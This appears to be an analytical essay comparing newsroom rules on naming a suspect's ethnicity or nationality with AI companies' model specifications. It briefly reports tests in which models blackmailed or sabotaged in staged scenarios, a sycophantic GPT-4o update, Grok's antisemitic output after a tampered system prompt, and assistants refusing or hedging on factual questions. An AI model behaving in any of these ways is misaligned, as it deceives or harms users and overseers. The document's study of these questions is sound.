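# What newsroom rules for reporting on social groups offer AI model specifications

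## Newsroom codes and model specifications

A newsroom code is a written set of rules for journalists, and a model specification is a published document in which an AI company says how its models should behave. Both need to cover how to write about social groups, such as people who share an ethnicity, religion, nationality or illness. Suppose the police in a small town arrest a man for assault and tell the local paper what country he comes from. The editor has to decide whether to print it. The same evening, a reader asks an AI assistant whether people from that country commit more crime. The editor is deciding about one article and knows the facts of the case, whereas the AI company wrote the assistant's rules months earlier for everyone who might ask a question like that.

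### Three kinds of newsroom code

News agencies write stylebooks, which are manuals of spelling, punctuation and word choice. The most important one in the United States belongs to the Associated Press (AP), a not-for-profit news cooperative founded in 1846. Much of it covers minor matters. For example, the 58th edition, published in May 2026, made "healthcare" one word, a change editors had requested for years. But the same book contains the AP's guidance on race. The new edition has a separate entry for Native Americans and Indigenous peoples, according to ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026), a conference report from an American society of editors.

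Even a plain usage entry can imply a claim about the world. The AP now prefers "crash" to "accident" when someone may have been negligent, because "accident" implies that nobody was to blame. Anna Jo Bratton, the stylebook's editor, told the conference that "it's important to be honest, not just technically accurate". The same reasoning applies to words for groups.

A committee of six people from across the company decides on changes. In PRSA's *From Oxford Commas to AI* (2026), an interview for a public relations trade body, Bratton said the committee consults AP reporters and outside language experts and watches which questions users send in. Her predecessor added a paragraph on commas after noticing that she kept explaining the same point. Inside the AP, editors enforce the guidance when they read copy, though Bratton admits she has let reporters write casually when they did so consistently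 and on purpose. No one enforces it outside the AP, and newsrooms often adjust it for their own audiences, as Poynter (2023) observed.

The AP stylebook is widely used outside the AP, mostly because other newsrooms lack the money to write their own. Doris Truong, writing for Poynter (2019), a nonprofit that trains journalists, said that most American newsrooms can't afford to develop a manual. (She disclosed that she had advised the AP on its race entries.) Public relations firms and brands follow AP style too. Journalism students learn it through quizzes, which makes it hard to unlearn. Colleen Newvine, the stylebook's product manager, says she still has to look up one spelling that the AP changed after her student days. So when six people rewrite an entry on race, the new wording ends up in a lot of text that no AP editor will ever see.

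That reach has made the stylebook a political target. In February 2025, during a dispute over whether the AP would write "Gulf of America", a White House official accused the agency of "weaponizing language through their stylebook". Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported the remark alongside an older conservative complaint that the AP favours liberal terms on gender, immigration, race and law enforcement.

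Outlets with more money write their own policies. *The New York Times* first compiled its own in 1895 and last issued a public edition in 2015. Its rules cover only one newsroom, a narrower scope than the AP's, but they are more binding because the paper employs the people who must follow them.

A national press code applies across many publications. A press council, usually run by the industry itself, maintains the code and decides complaints under it. The German Press Council drew up Germany's code with the press associations and presented it to the federal president in December 1973. Under the procedure in the council's *German Press Code* (2017), anyone may complain in writing, though not anonymously, and as a rule within a year of publication. The paper has three weeks to respond. A committee then decides the case, and members sit out cases involving their own publishing house. If the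 committee upholds the complaint, it can issue an advice notice, a disapproval or a reprimand. A reprimanded paper normally has to publish the reprimand and tell readers which principle it broke. The procedure includes no fines, so it relies largely on public embarrassment.

### What a model specification is

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and released a new one in January 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September.

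OpenAI sorts its rules by who can change them. No one can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, including users and the developers who build products on the model. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want, and they apply until someone asks for something else. Context alone can change a default on tone, but changing a default on truthfulness or objectivity takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI adds worked examples for borderline cases, usually with one good answer and one bad one. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad answer opens with ethical questions the user didn't ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this system as of March. The company reorganised the document around five values in October, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found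 the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's model specification, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. OpenAI wrote the March version mainly for human readers. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, its model, and uses much of it to explain its reasons. Anthropic argues that firm rules are predictable and easy to test but go wrong in situations nobody foresaw, so it keeps them for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise relies on judgement.

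Journalists know this problem well. Andale Gross, a former race and ethnicity news editor at the AP, said in a training video that "some rules themselves require you to make a decision". He was talking about punctuating phrases, but his point is at least as true of a rule on when to mention somebody's nationality.

### From the text to the model

Reporters can follow a stylebook as soon as they have read it, but an AI company must first turn its specification into training material. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. It has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers, which help train later versions.

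*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such process in detail. Researchers at the company split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult ethical problem. Claude drafted an answer to each, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant section. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten conversations and tested whether it would misbehave in staged situations, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging a rival's research. The rewriting step mattered most. The model misbehaved in 19% of tests without it, compared with about 1% with it.

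When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on some 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the test, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. They also found that models learned the constitution's contents better from ordinary-looking documents about it than from conversations, though they warn that a model may memorise the text without internalising it.

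If the pattern holds for speech about groups, training a model on many correct answers about nationality and crime won't help it much with a question about religion and welfare, and a company would do better to train on the reasons as well. This is a guess, because the experiments were about blackmail and sabotage, which are very different from describing a minority fairly.

Companies use the same documents to grade their models. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, put together 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's Spec, each with a note on what counts as compliance. A second model grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. The older GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

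The improvement is probably real, but part of it comes from judging old models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training those models. With 596 conversations for 225 clauses, there are fewer than three per clause, and most are everyday requests that don't try to trick the model. The overall score doesn't show how a model answers the question about nationality and crime.

So the published text and the model's behaviour can differ, and the companies say as much. OpenAI gives four reasons:

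- Training may lag behind the latest version of the document.
- Training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that users will come up with.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then go astray somewhere new.

When OpenAI released the October 2026 version it said again that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

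Outsiders have a harder time telling how large the gap is. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan calls the existing evidence patchy and worries that a company could respond to criticism by editing the document without changing the model. He also warns that requiring companies to publish their compliance records would give them a reason to write vaguer rules.

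In one of his cases, xAI's chatbot Grok began making frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before any conversation starts. The company's risk framework of the following month still described no measures against such a change. A well-written rule on how to talk about Jews would not have helped much, because the failure occurred after the stage at which such rules are written.

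### The two harms

Newsroom codes and model specifications both address the risk of feeding a false belief about a group, or of exaggerating one that has a little truth in it. If a newspaper prints an arrested man's nationality, some readers may conclude that people from his country are dangerous, even if every word of the article is accurate. The German Press Council warns editors that such references "could stir up prejudices against minorities". A report about one man doesn't show how common such men are, but readers can easily take it as if it did. Truong makes a milder version of the point about American reporting, where mentioning race can add nuance but can also reinforce a stereotype without the reporter noticing.

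Leaving true things out does harm as well. A reader who hears the man's nationality from a neighbour may decide that the paper hides things, and a reader who doesn't hear it may guess wrongly. The German Press Council counts accurate informing of the public among the overriding principles of the press, so editors under its code have to respect both concerns at once. OpenAI addressed the concern about omission in the 2025 version of its Spec, writing that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", a line that Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* highlighted. Bratton says the AP now tries to explain whom it consulted and how it reached a decision because people are having a hard time trusting the media. The White House complaint, whatever its merits, shows that some of the audience sees a political slant in wording that the AP considers neutral.

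For an editor, reducing one of the two harms roughly means increasing the other, since a person's nationality is either reported or left out. This is mostly not true for an assistant, which can cause both harms with one vague answer. Suppose a user asks about crime and the assistant replies only that crime has many causes and that one shouldn't generalise. The user doesn't learn what figures exist. If the user already had an exaggerated idea of the difference between groups, the answer doesn't correct it, and its evasiveness may even seem to confirm it. An answer that gives the size of the difference and what is known about its causes may avoid both harms, provided that decent figures have been collected.

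Anyone who writes rules against these harms has to make several decisions. They can start with what AI companies have already written about groups and how an assistant differs from a newspaper, because some newsroom rules won't work for an assistant. Next they have to decide, as an editor does, whether to mention the group at all, and consider the evidence on how readers respond when a paper names it or leaves it out. If they do mention it, they need a word for it, and a nationality, a country of birth and an ethnic label can all fit the same man while suggesting different things. The assistant's user asked about a difference in crime, so the next decision is which number to give and what to compare it with. Illness needs separate treatment because a person's group can bear on medical advice. Poverty, work and welfare do too, because a figure without context can easily sound like blame. After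 that, the rules have to be applied to actual requests, and someone has to test them, hear complaints and rewrite whatever fails.

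## What model specifications say about groups, and how an assistant differs from a newspaper

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told OpenAI's models to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", according to the rule list in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025 the company had separate rules on fairness and on hateful content, both listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The document has kept changing, and the version of 27 October 2025 shows in detail how OpenAI wanted its models to talk about groups.

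### OpenAI's clauses on groups

In that version OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to uphold fairness "by considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". When the assistant helps someone make a decision, it shouldn't favour or disfavour people because of a protected trait unless the law or the context calls for it, as with an age limit. In the worked example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, once as Mike and once as Maria. Mike gets 5 out of 5, and giving Maria 4.5 counts as a violation. The fairness rule is one of the Spec's hard rules, which OpenAI calls root rules.

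The same clause also warns against overdoing it, saying the assistant "shouldn't shy away from discussing differences". In the example, a user asks for scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, by ethnicity and by parents' education. In the good answer, the assistant looks up the averages for 2024. Asian students averaged 1228 and white students 1083. Students whose parents had no high school diploma averaged 903, and those whose parents had only that diploma averaged 961. The assistant then adds that the differences come from "a complex interplay of underlying factors", including socioeconomic status and access to good education. The bad answer is a refusal, which OpenAI labels "Unwilling to discuss facts".

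The refusal is easy to learn from because few people would defend it, but the caveat is harder. The clause doesn't require one, and the example doesn't make clear whether a model should learn to add such a sentence to every table of group averages or only to those about ethnicity. The claim about causes also has no citation, though the scores do, and it doesn't indicate how much of the gap either factor accounts for. A better approach, suggested by the user's question, would be to give scores by ethnicity *within* each level of parental education, if the College Board publishes them. Parents' education is a rough measure of background, so those scores would show how much of the 145-point gap remains among students with similarly educated parents.

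The ban on hateful content is also a root rule. It covers slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, "etc." The list doesn't name nationality, illness or poverty, so the rule covers them only if "etc." includes them. The assistant may still quote hateful material to analyse it. If a user wants an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, the assistant should give one, mark it clearly as propaganda and explain the harm.

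Two adverts for a roommate show which exclusions OpenAI lets the assistant write. Asked to include "no white people" in one and "no parents" in the other, the assistant leaves out the first but writes the second, although American housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups.

A true statement that puts a group in a bad light is harder to handle. A crime rate isn't an insult, though people often use one that way. OpenAI also tells its models that when two root rules conflict, they should "default to inaction". If a model saw the question about nationality and crime as a conflict between discussing differences and avoiding demeaning language, it would refuse to answer, which the SAT example shows to be wrong. The text allows this outcome, though OpenAI probably didn't intend it, since most of its root rules are about much graver dangers.

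Under the Spec's default "Assume an objective point of view", the assistant should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting or citing someone. This is the closest the Spec comes to a stylebook entry. The assistant should also describe less mainstream traditions with context and respect. In the example, a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the bad answer adds that modern courts should probably replace it. The good answer reports criticism of some rulings, so respect here doesn't rule out unflattering facts.

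OpenAI doesn't want neutrality to turn into hedging. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the assistant should say "Yes". A separate default on honesty forbids "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding", which OpenAI calls lying by omission.

### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the old chapter headings with the new ones. Chapters named after the five values replaced "Stay in bounds", which had held the rules on fairness and hate, and "Seek the truth together", which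 had held the rule on objectivity.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that objectivity remained one of the stronger defaults. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI didn't change its red lines, which forbid using its models for persecution or "targeted or scaled exclusion". The company dropped most of its guidance on style, including instructions to be warm and to love humanity. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had also removed "kindness", and thought it was a mistake to treat such things as matters of style.

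Neither comparison mentions the fairness clause, the SAT example or the ban on hateful content. All three probably survive in some form, because a reviewer looking for important changes would likely have noticed their removal. But OpenAI reworded many passages piecemeal, so their wording may have changed since the October 2025 version.

The most interesting addition for this subject is a principle under "Act with care". According to 日本時事新聞, it says that GPT, as the document now calls the model, should follow the social and professional norms of the situation, because its work also affects people who appear in a task or rely on the result. A journalist who has GPT draft a crime story for a German paper works under the German press code, so on a natural reading GPT should apply that code without being told to. This principle may matter more for groups than anything OpenAI removed, though it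 is hard to tell from the principle alone how far the company means it to go.

Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so teach little about hard cases. The older SAT example has the same weakness.

### Anthropic's constitution and the US government's rules

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair by default to people across the political spectrum, to be accurate on politically sensitive subjects and to prefer neutral words to loaded ones. The constitution has nothing like the SAT example. When a request might do harm, Claude should weigh many values, including equal treatment of individuals, protection of vulnerable groups, privacy and access to information. A business that builds on Claude can't have it discriminate illegally against users, but hateful content isn't among the few things that Anthropic forbids absolutely.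 Someone who objects to one of Claude's answers usually has to argue that the model weighed these values badly, rather than point to a clause as they could with GPT.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral, meaning that developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors can partly meet the requirement to be open about built-in judgements by disclosing documents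 such as their model specifications.

The order focuses on social groups. It treats suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex as a form of bias, along with changing the race of historical figures in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done. It also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as concepts that developers shouldn't build into their models.

A model that refused the SAT question would fail this test. The caveat would probably pass, since it mentions only economic status and education. But if good studies found that discrimination caused part of some other gap, an official might consider an assistant ideological for reporting this, even though leaving it out would suppress a fact about race. The principle of truthfulness favours reporting the finding with its evidence. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company that trains one model for everybody may find it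 simpler to follow the same rules everywhere.

### What the texts leave open

Suppose a user asks why burglaries rose in their city last year, and people of one nationality make up a large share of those arrested. Under OpenAI's fairness clause, the assistant should ignore irrelevant details, and under the honesty rule, it should not withhold anything that would materially change the user's understanding. Whether it should volunteer the nationality therefore depends on whether nationality helps explain the rise, and OpenAI offers no test for that. A group can make up a large share of arrests every year without contributing to an increase.

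The documents give even less guidance on word choice. OpenAI warns against subjective terms and Anthropic against loaded ones, but neither company lists the terms to avoid. The SAT answer copies the College Board's categories, one of which, "Asian," covers students with roots in dozens of countries.

If the assistant does give burglary figures for people of that nationality, it needs a comparison group, which could be all other residents or only those of the same age and sex. The results may differ widely, because young men commit a lot of burglaries and an immigrant group may contain many young men. Neither company tells its model which comparison to give first or when to give both.

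How much explanation an assistant should give is also an open question. The SAT answer includes one sentence of explanation. A user who asks for "just the numbers" presumably doesn't want even that, but someone collecting figures for a hostile leaflet would ask in the same words. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing these documents. Newsroom codes at least contain answers that editors have tried on real stories. Whether those answers suit an assistant depends on how its work differs from a newspaper's.

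### Who brings up the group

A newspaper reports a few of the many assaults that happen and chooses which facts about each suspect to print. Many editors apply some form of relevance test, mentioning a suspect's group only if readers need it to understand the event. An assistant asked "do people from that country commit more crime?" doesn't have this choice, because the user has already named the group and an answer that avoided it wouldn't address the question. The case for borrowing the relevance test is therefore weak for direct questions.

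The comparison with a newspaper is much stronger when the assistant selects the facts. People ask assistants to write stories, compile news digests and summarise court reports, and a nationality appears in the result only if the model includes it. Summaries are awkward because OpenAI lets the assistant transform text that a user supplies, even text the assistant wouldn't write itself, as long as it adds nothing objectionable. If a user asks for a three-sentence summary of an article that gives a suspect's nationality, the assistant may keep that detail, though an editor applying the relevance test would often cut it. Cutting it is easy to defend when it is minor, but the user has the original and may suspect the assistant of hiding something.

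Questions also contain assumptions. "Why are they so violent?" assumes that the group is violent, and an assistant that starts listing causes has accepted that premise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Newsroom codes offer less help with this because editors write their own headlines, while an assistant responds to questions worded by its users.

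When a newspaper leaves out a suspect's nationality, it does so partly to be fair to that person, who is named and may face trial. Assistants are usually asked about crime in general, so there is no suspect to treat unfairly. Their answers could still harm other people in the group, so the case for borrowing the newspaper's rule is weaker but still holds.

### One text for millions of conversations

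An editor who is unsure can call the police, ask a colleague or hold the story for a day. The model has only its training and whatever it can look up, and it has to answer everybody. If a million people asked about some group and the model got 1% of the answers wrong, it would give 10,000 wrong answers. The errors might well lean in the same direction because they would all come from one model, whereas separate newspapers' mistakes vary at least a little. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar point and asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that works best across all of them.

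This weakens the case for rules that rely on an editor's discretion. Under the public-interest test in some codes, a paper may name a suspect's group if the public has a justified interest in knowing it. Experienced editors share some sense of what "justified" means from past cases and arguments with one another. A model needs many worked examples to develop a comparable sense, and the Spec's examples mostly cover easier problems.

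Rules about consistency are better candidates for borrowing. Newsrooms easily slip into selective naming, mentioning a person's group more often for some groups than for others, because different people decide on different days and nobody sees the pattern. An AI company can ask its model the same question a thousand times, changing only the nationality, and compare the answers. The Mike and Maria example is a small version of that test. A newsroom can count its past articles, but it can't test how it would have covered the same crime with a different suspect.

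An assistant has more freedom than an editor to adapt its explanations to the reader. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, while an assistant can often tell whether it is talking to a criminologist or a frightened neighbour, and can reasonably explain things differently to each. It should still give both the same figure, because otherwise it would be telling people what suits them.

### Silence and refusal

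When a newspaper leaves out a suspect's nationality, most readers never learn that it had the information, but a user whose question is refused sees at once that the assistant is holding back. The case for borrowing a newsroom rule is therefore weak wherever the rule's default is silence, because the assistant can't follow it without the user noticing.

If an assistant reports a group's high crime rate but leaves out that the group is unusually young, the user won't notice the omission, and probably nobody else will. A newspaper article is public, so rival papers and members of the group can challenge it, but an assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history. Newsroom habits for handling figures, such as naming the source and admitting what the numbers don't cover, are therefore even more valuable to an assistant than to a newspaper.

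### Follow-up questions and changed defaults

A newspaper has to put the necessary background into the article because readers can't ask questions. An assistant can reply in two sentences and leave the rest until the user wants it. This weakens the case for copying rules that always require full context. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI treats unwanted context as a fault. Its example of a bad answer to a user who asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day is a lecture about marginalised communities. But many users won't ask a second question, so background that changes the meaning of a number, such as the age of the group, belongs in the first reply. Longer accounts of history can wait.

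Users can also pressure the assistant in follow-ups. After a careful answer about crime rates, a user might reply, "so they *are* more dangerous", and the assistant has to decide how much of that to accept. Newsroom codes offer little guidance here, because an article stays as the editor left it whatever a reader says. Models have a poor record with this kind of pressure. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic despite OpenAI's written rules.

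Developers can change the rules, within limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action gets a plain "No". OpenAI accepts this answer, though it admits that the user may not know about the instruction. Newspapers have slants too, but readers generally know which paper they are reading. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation mustn't introduce biases or omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. A federal agency that bought the developer's product could object under the executive order, because its staff couldn't see the judgement built into the answers.

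National press codes disagree, but because defaults are adjustable, OpenAI doesn't have to choose between a German rule and an American one for the whole world. A German publisher can put the German press code into the developer's instructions, much as newsrooms adapt the AP's stylebook for their own audiences, and the model should follow it wherever no higher rule forbids that. But if OpenAI adopted a borrowed rule as a guideline, the weakest level, it could be too easy to override, since a hint in the conversation might be enough. If OpenAI made it a root rule instead, it would bind everyone, including the criminologist and the novelist.

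## Deciding when to mention a suspect's group

Newsrooms have tried four rules for deciding whether a crime story should give a suspect's ethnicity, religion or nationality. Most American papers once routinely labelled Black people but not white people. Over several decades they moved to a relevance test, giving the group only if it helped explain the event. German editors used a similar test until 2017, when the German Press Council replaced it with a looser public-interest test. By then, a newspaper in Dresden had adopted a rule of always naming the group, for Germans as well as foreigners. Editors usually changed a rule after it had embarrassed them, so the history shows fairly well how each rule fails.

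### Routine labelling in American newspapers

A Southern newspaper once ran an item about a man who had smoked in bed and escaped unhurt. The reporter introduced him as "Ivory Jefferson, Negro, 31, Beaumont, Tex., truck driver". Poynter (2002) took the example from the paper's archive and explained that the paper gave the race of anyone in the news who wasn't white.

In *Race in The News* (1949), the Southern Regional Council, a group working for better race relations, complained that Southern papers almost always identified Black people by race but identified white people only for clarity or to avoid a libel suit. Editors also treated a crime by a Black person as bigger news than a crime against one, so the label repeatedly appeared in stories about bad news.

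Editors defended these practices as objective. Jones (2025), in *Racializing Objectivity*, reviews Gwyneth Mellinger's history of how white Southern editors used journalistic standards to defend segregation. These editors argued that an objective story had to say when someone in it was Black, but they treated white people as the norm and didn't require the same for them. If the aim had simply been to give readers the facts, the papers would have identified white people by race too.

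Black critics made the same point, observing that no paper ever ran the headline "White killer held". *The Press*, Time's column on journalism, reported this after the New York Sun put a Black suspect's race in a front-page headline. *The New York Times* responded with an editorial against "extending Jim Crowism to the printed page" (Jim Crow was the South's system of segregation). After that, the paper identified people as Black only for "a legitimate purpose" or when they had won some honour. Time noted, however, that many Northern papers and almost all Southern dailies still labelled all Black people by race.

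The Southern Regional Council sent its pamphlet to every white daily in the South, and by March 1950 it knew of scores that had changed their policies. The Chattanooga Times and the Richmond Times-Dispatch already used something close to a relevance test. Papers also had a financial reason to change, because they wanted Black readers once advertisers took an interest in them. Routine labelling faded only in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Racial Proxies in Daily News* (Messer-Kruse, 2016), and it didn't vanish. In 2011 an editor at the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette told a reporter that its police column used whatever information the police provided, including race (Poynter, *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette ‘Police Beat’ column identifies suspects by race*).

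### Early trouble with leaving race out

While the old practice was still common in the South, some New York editors were already overdoing the new one. When a woman kidnapped a six-week-old baby in Brooklyn, police said in their alarm that both were Black. Only one Manhattan daily reported that the baby was Black. Another mentioned the woman's missing upper teeth and open-toed shoes but not her skin colour. Time complained in another of its *The Press* columns that the papers had withheld a clue from people who might have helped, and had left the false impression that a Black woman had taken a white baby.

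Most newspapers that banned racial labels made an exception for wanted felons, so the editors could have printed the description under their own rules. They had learned to avoid mentioning race and did so even when the reason for avoiding it didn't apply.

Time also argued that leaving out suspects' race hid a difference in crime rates. It reported that Black people made up 10% of New York's population and committed about 35% of the crime. But printing the rates is a better way to tell readers this than labelling individual suspects. Editors choose which crimes to cover, so a reader who counted the labels would learn as much about the editors' choices as about crime.

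Leaving out the label also doesn't always conceal the group. One Los Angeles editor described complaints from Mexican-American groups about stories on gang fights. The paper protested that it hadn't written "Mexican", and the groups answered, "You don't have to", since the boys' names were enough to tell readers.

Place names can also indicate race. Messer-Kruse studied nine years of the Toledo Blade, the daily paper of an Ohio city, and compared the paper's names for parts of the city with the map and the census. Much of what the paper called "North Toledo" lay south of places it called "West Toledo". The names matched race more closely than geography. Fewer than 15% of the "West Toledo" addresses were in areas with a nonwhite majority, compared with 82% in "North Toledo" and all of those in "Central Toledo". The paper placed a theatre used mostly by white amateurs in "West Toledo", but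 when someone robbed a shop a couple of doors away, it placed the shop in "Central Toledo".

Messer-Kruse considers these terms euphemisms for race. The correlation can't show what reporters intended, and local people may simply talk that way. But readers who knew Toledo could still guess a lot about a suspect from the address.

The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson appointed to explain the riots of the 1960s, put less weight on labels. In its 1968 report, excerpted in History Matters' *The Communications Media, Ironically, Have Failed to Communicate*, the commission accused the press of writing "from the standpoint of a white man's world". The press seldom conveyed what life in Black neighbourhoods was like, and fewer than 5% of its editorial employees were Black. The commission wanted papers to treat ordinary news about Black people like ordinary news about anyone else. A relevance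 test can't achieve that, because it only governs which details go into a story an editor has already chosen.

The commission also opposed playing down bad news. In one of its surveys, 79% of 567 residents of Black neighbourhoods had first heard of their city's riot by word of mouth. The commission warned that ignoring such events would only reduce confidence in the media and help people who spread rumours. German editors faced this problem about fifty years later.

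### Guideline 12.1 and the Cologne assaults

Germany's relevance test was guideline 12.1 of the press code. *Das Dilemma der Medien* (Fricke, 2016) quotes Heribert Prantl of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, who recalled that the guideline dated from a time when papers reporting crimes by American soldiers very often pointed out that the men were Black. Prantl thought it had also helped to reduce discrimination against Roma.

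Until 2017 the guideline allowed a newspaper to mention that a suspect belonged to a religious, ethnic or other minority only if there was a justifiable factual connection that helped readers understand the event. A story about the Italian mafia could mention that a suspect was Italian, but a story about a kiosk robbery usually could not mention that the robber was a Serb or a Turk.

On New Year's Eve 2015, groups of men robbed and sexually assaulted women in Cologne. Witnesses described the men as North African or Arab, but most German outlets at first left this out, and critics accused them of a cover-up. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, has explained the omission in two ways. *Press code debate* (2016) says journalists, police and politicians were reluctant to mention the men's origins because doing so would cast doubt on the government's refugee policy. *Reporting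 ethnicity in crime news* (2017) says the outlets were following professional ethics. Both explanations may be true, of different people. But readers couldn't tell whether an editor was applying the press code or protecting the government, so the charge of a cover-up was hard to answer.

The code didn't require editors to withhold the Cologne attackers' suspected origin. Lutz Tillmanns, the press council's managing director, said the media mustn't conceal it if police and victims had good reason to think the attackers came from North Africa. As in Brooklyn, editors had been more cautious than their rule required.

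The council met in March 2016 and kept the guideline. In the German Press Council's *Keine Änderung im Kodex* (2016), its spokesman Manfred Protze rejected the charge of censorship. He argued that journalists always select facts by importance, and that an editor acts responsibly by omitting a detail that explains little and may do a lot of harm. He also offered help to newsrooms unsure how to apply the rule. By then newspapers were mentioning ethnicity much more often than before Cologne, according to a University of Munich study that DW reported, although crime statistics showed no marked increase in foreign offenders.

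A murder in Freiburg, in which the suspect was a 17-year-old Afghan, reopened the argument that December. The main public television news programme initially didn't cover the case, judging it to be of regional interest. Tanit Koch, editor-in-chief of the tabloid Bild, called the guideline "unjustified self-censorship". Another editor, Christian Lindner, wanted it reworded so that the media would no longer be suspected of hiding things for political reasons. The writer Kathrin Spoerr objected that the code reflected a great deal of trust in journalists and hardly any in readers.

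### The newspaper that named everyone

The *Sächsische Zeitung* in Dresden had stopped following the guideline that July. It announced under the headline "Facts against rumours" that it would always give offenders' nationality. The Berlin daily *taz* pointed out that the *Sächsische Zeitung* was knowingly breaching the press code.

Dresden was the home of Pegida, an anti-Islam movement whose marchers shouted "lying press". TU Dresden's *Sollen Journalisten die Nationalität von Tätern angeben?* (2016) describes a representative survey of the newspaper's readers by Lutz Hagen, a communication researcher at the university. Many readers had written to accuse the newspaper of shielding foreign offenders, unaware that the press code restricted what it could print. junge Welt, a left-wing daily that opposed the change, reported that one subscriber in four believed the newspaper hid offenders' origins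 out of consideration for the offenders. Almost half of those surveyed thought journalists were under orders to leave out this information.

Hagen also found that people greatly overestimated the share of crime committed by foreigners. He expected their estimates to improve once they saw how many suspects were German. Leaving out suspects' nationality clearly hadn't prevented the overestimate, though the survey can't show that the omission caused it.

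Unlike the other rules, always naming a suspect's origin leaves readers no omissions to interpret. Economists have since found that concern about immigration fell after the paper's change, though the rule also adds nationality to stories where readers wouldn't have missed it, such as those about bicycle theft. Georg Ruhrmann, who studies the portrayal of migrants, warned that more stereotypes could slip in, depending on the journalist. The rule also doesn't correct the choice of stories. A paper that covers every burglary by a foreigner but few by Germans will mislead its readers even if it always gives the suspect's nationality.

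### The 2017 revision and its conditions

The German Press Council changed the guideline on 22 March 2017. Under the new text, given in the council's *Plenum beschließt neue Richtlinie 12.1* (2017), editors should still generally not mention a suspect's minority group unless there is "justified public interest". They no longer need to find a connection between the group and the event. infonews.ca's *German media watchdog OKs change to reporting migrant crimes* reported that outlets had complained that the old test was hard to apply to breaking news and that readers turned to dubious social media pages when outlets left the group out.

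"Public interest" is vague, so the council published guidance in May, explaining in German Press Council's *Leitsätze erleichtern praktische Handhabung in der Redaktion* (2017) that it would revise it in the light of newsroom experience. German Press Council's *Practice Guidelines* give seven conditions that can count in favour of mentioning the group:

- The crime is especially serious or unusual, such as murder, torture or terrorism.
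- A larger group committed it, and a considerable share of them had a common origin, as in Cologne.
- The suspect's life story matters to the report, for instance because a refugee had committed similar crimes on the way to Germany.
- The report is about the link between a group and a type of crime, such as the drug trade in a particular place.
- The suspect used the group's own structures, such as a clan's code of silence or sales channels abroad.
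- The group led to special treatment in the investigation, as when a judge detains a foreigner who could easily flee abroad.
- Someone in the trial made an issue of it, such as a defence lawyer who asks for a mild sentence because of the group's traditions for settling conflicts.

Three conditions count against it:

- The mention merely feeds a stereotype or disparages the group.
- The paper gives the group undue prominence, for example by putting it in the headline or repeating it.
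- The writer uses it only for style.

The list of reasons for mentioning a suspect's group isn't complete. The German original, the German Press Council's *Praxis-Leitsätze*, includes the words "among other things", which the English version omits. Curiosity doesn't count as public interest, even when many people share it, and an editor can't defer to the police just because the police named the group first. The council also advises newspapers to make clear in the article why it mentions the group.

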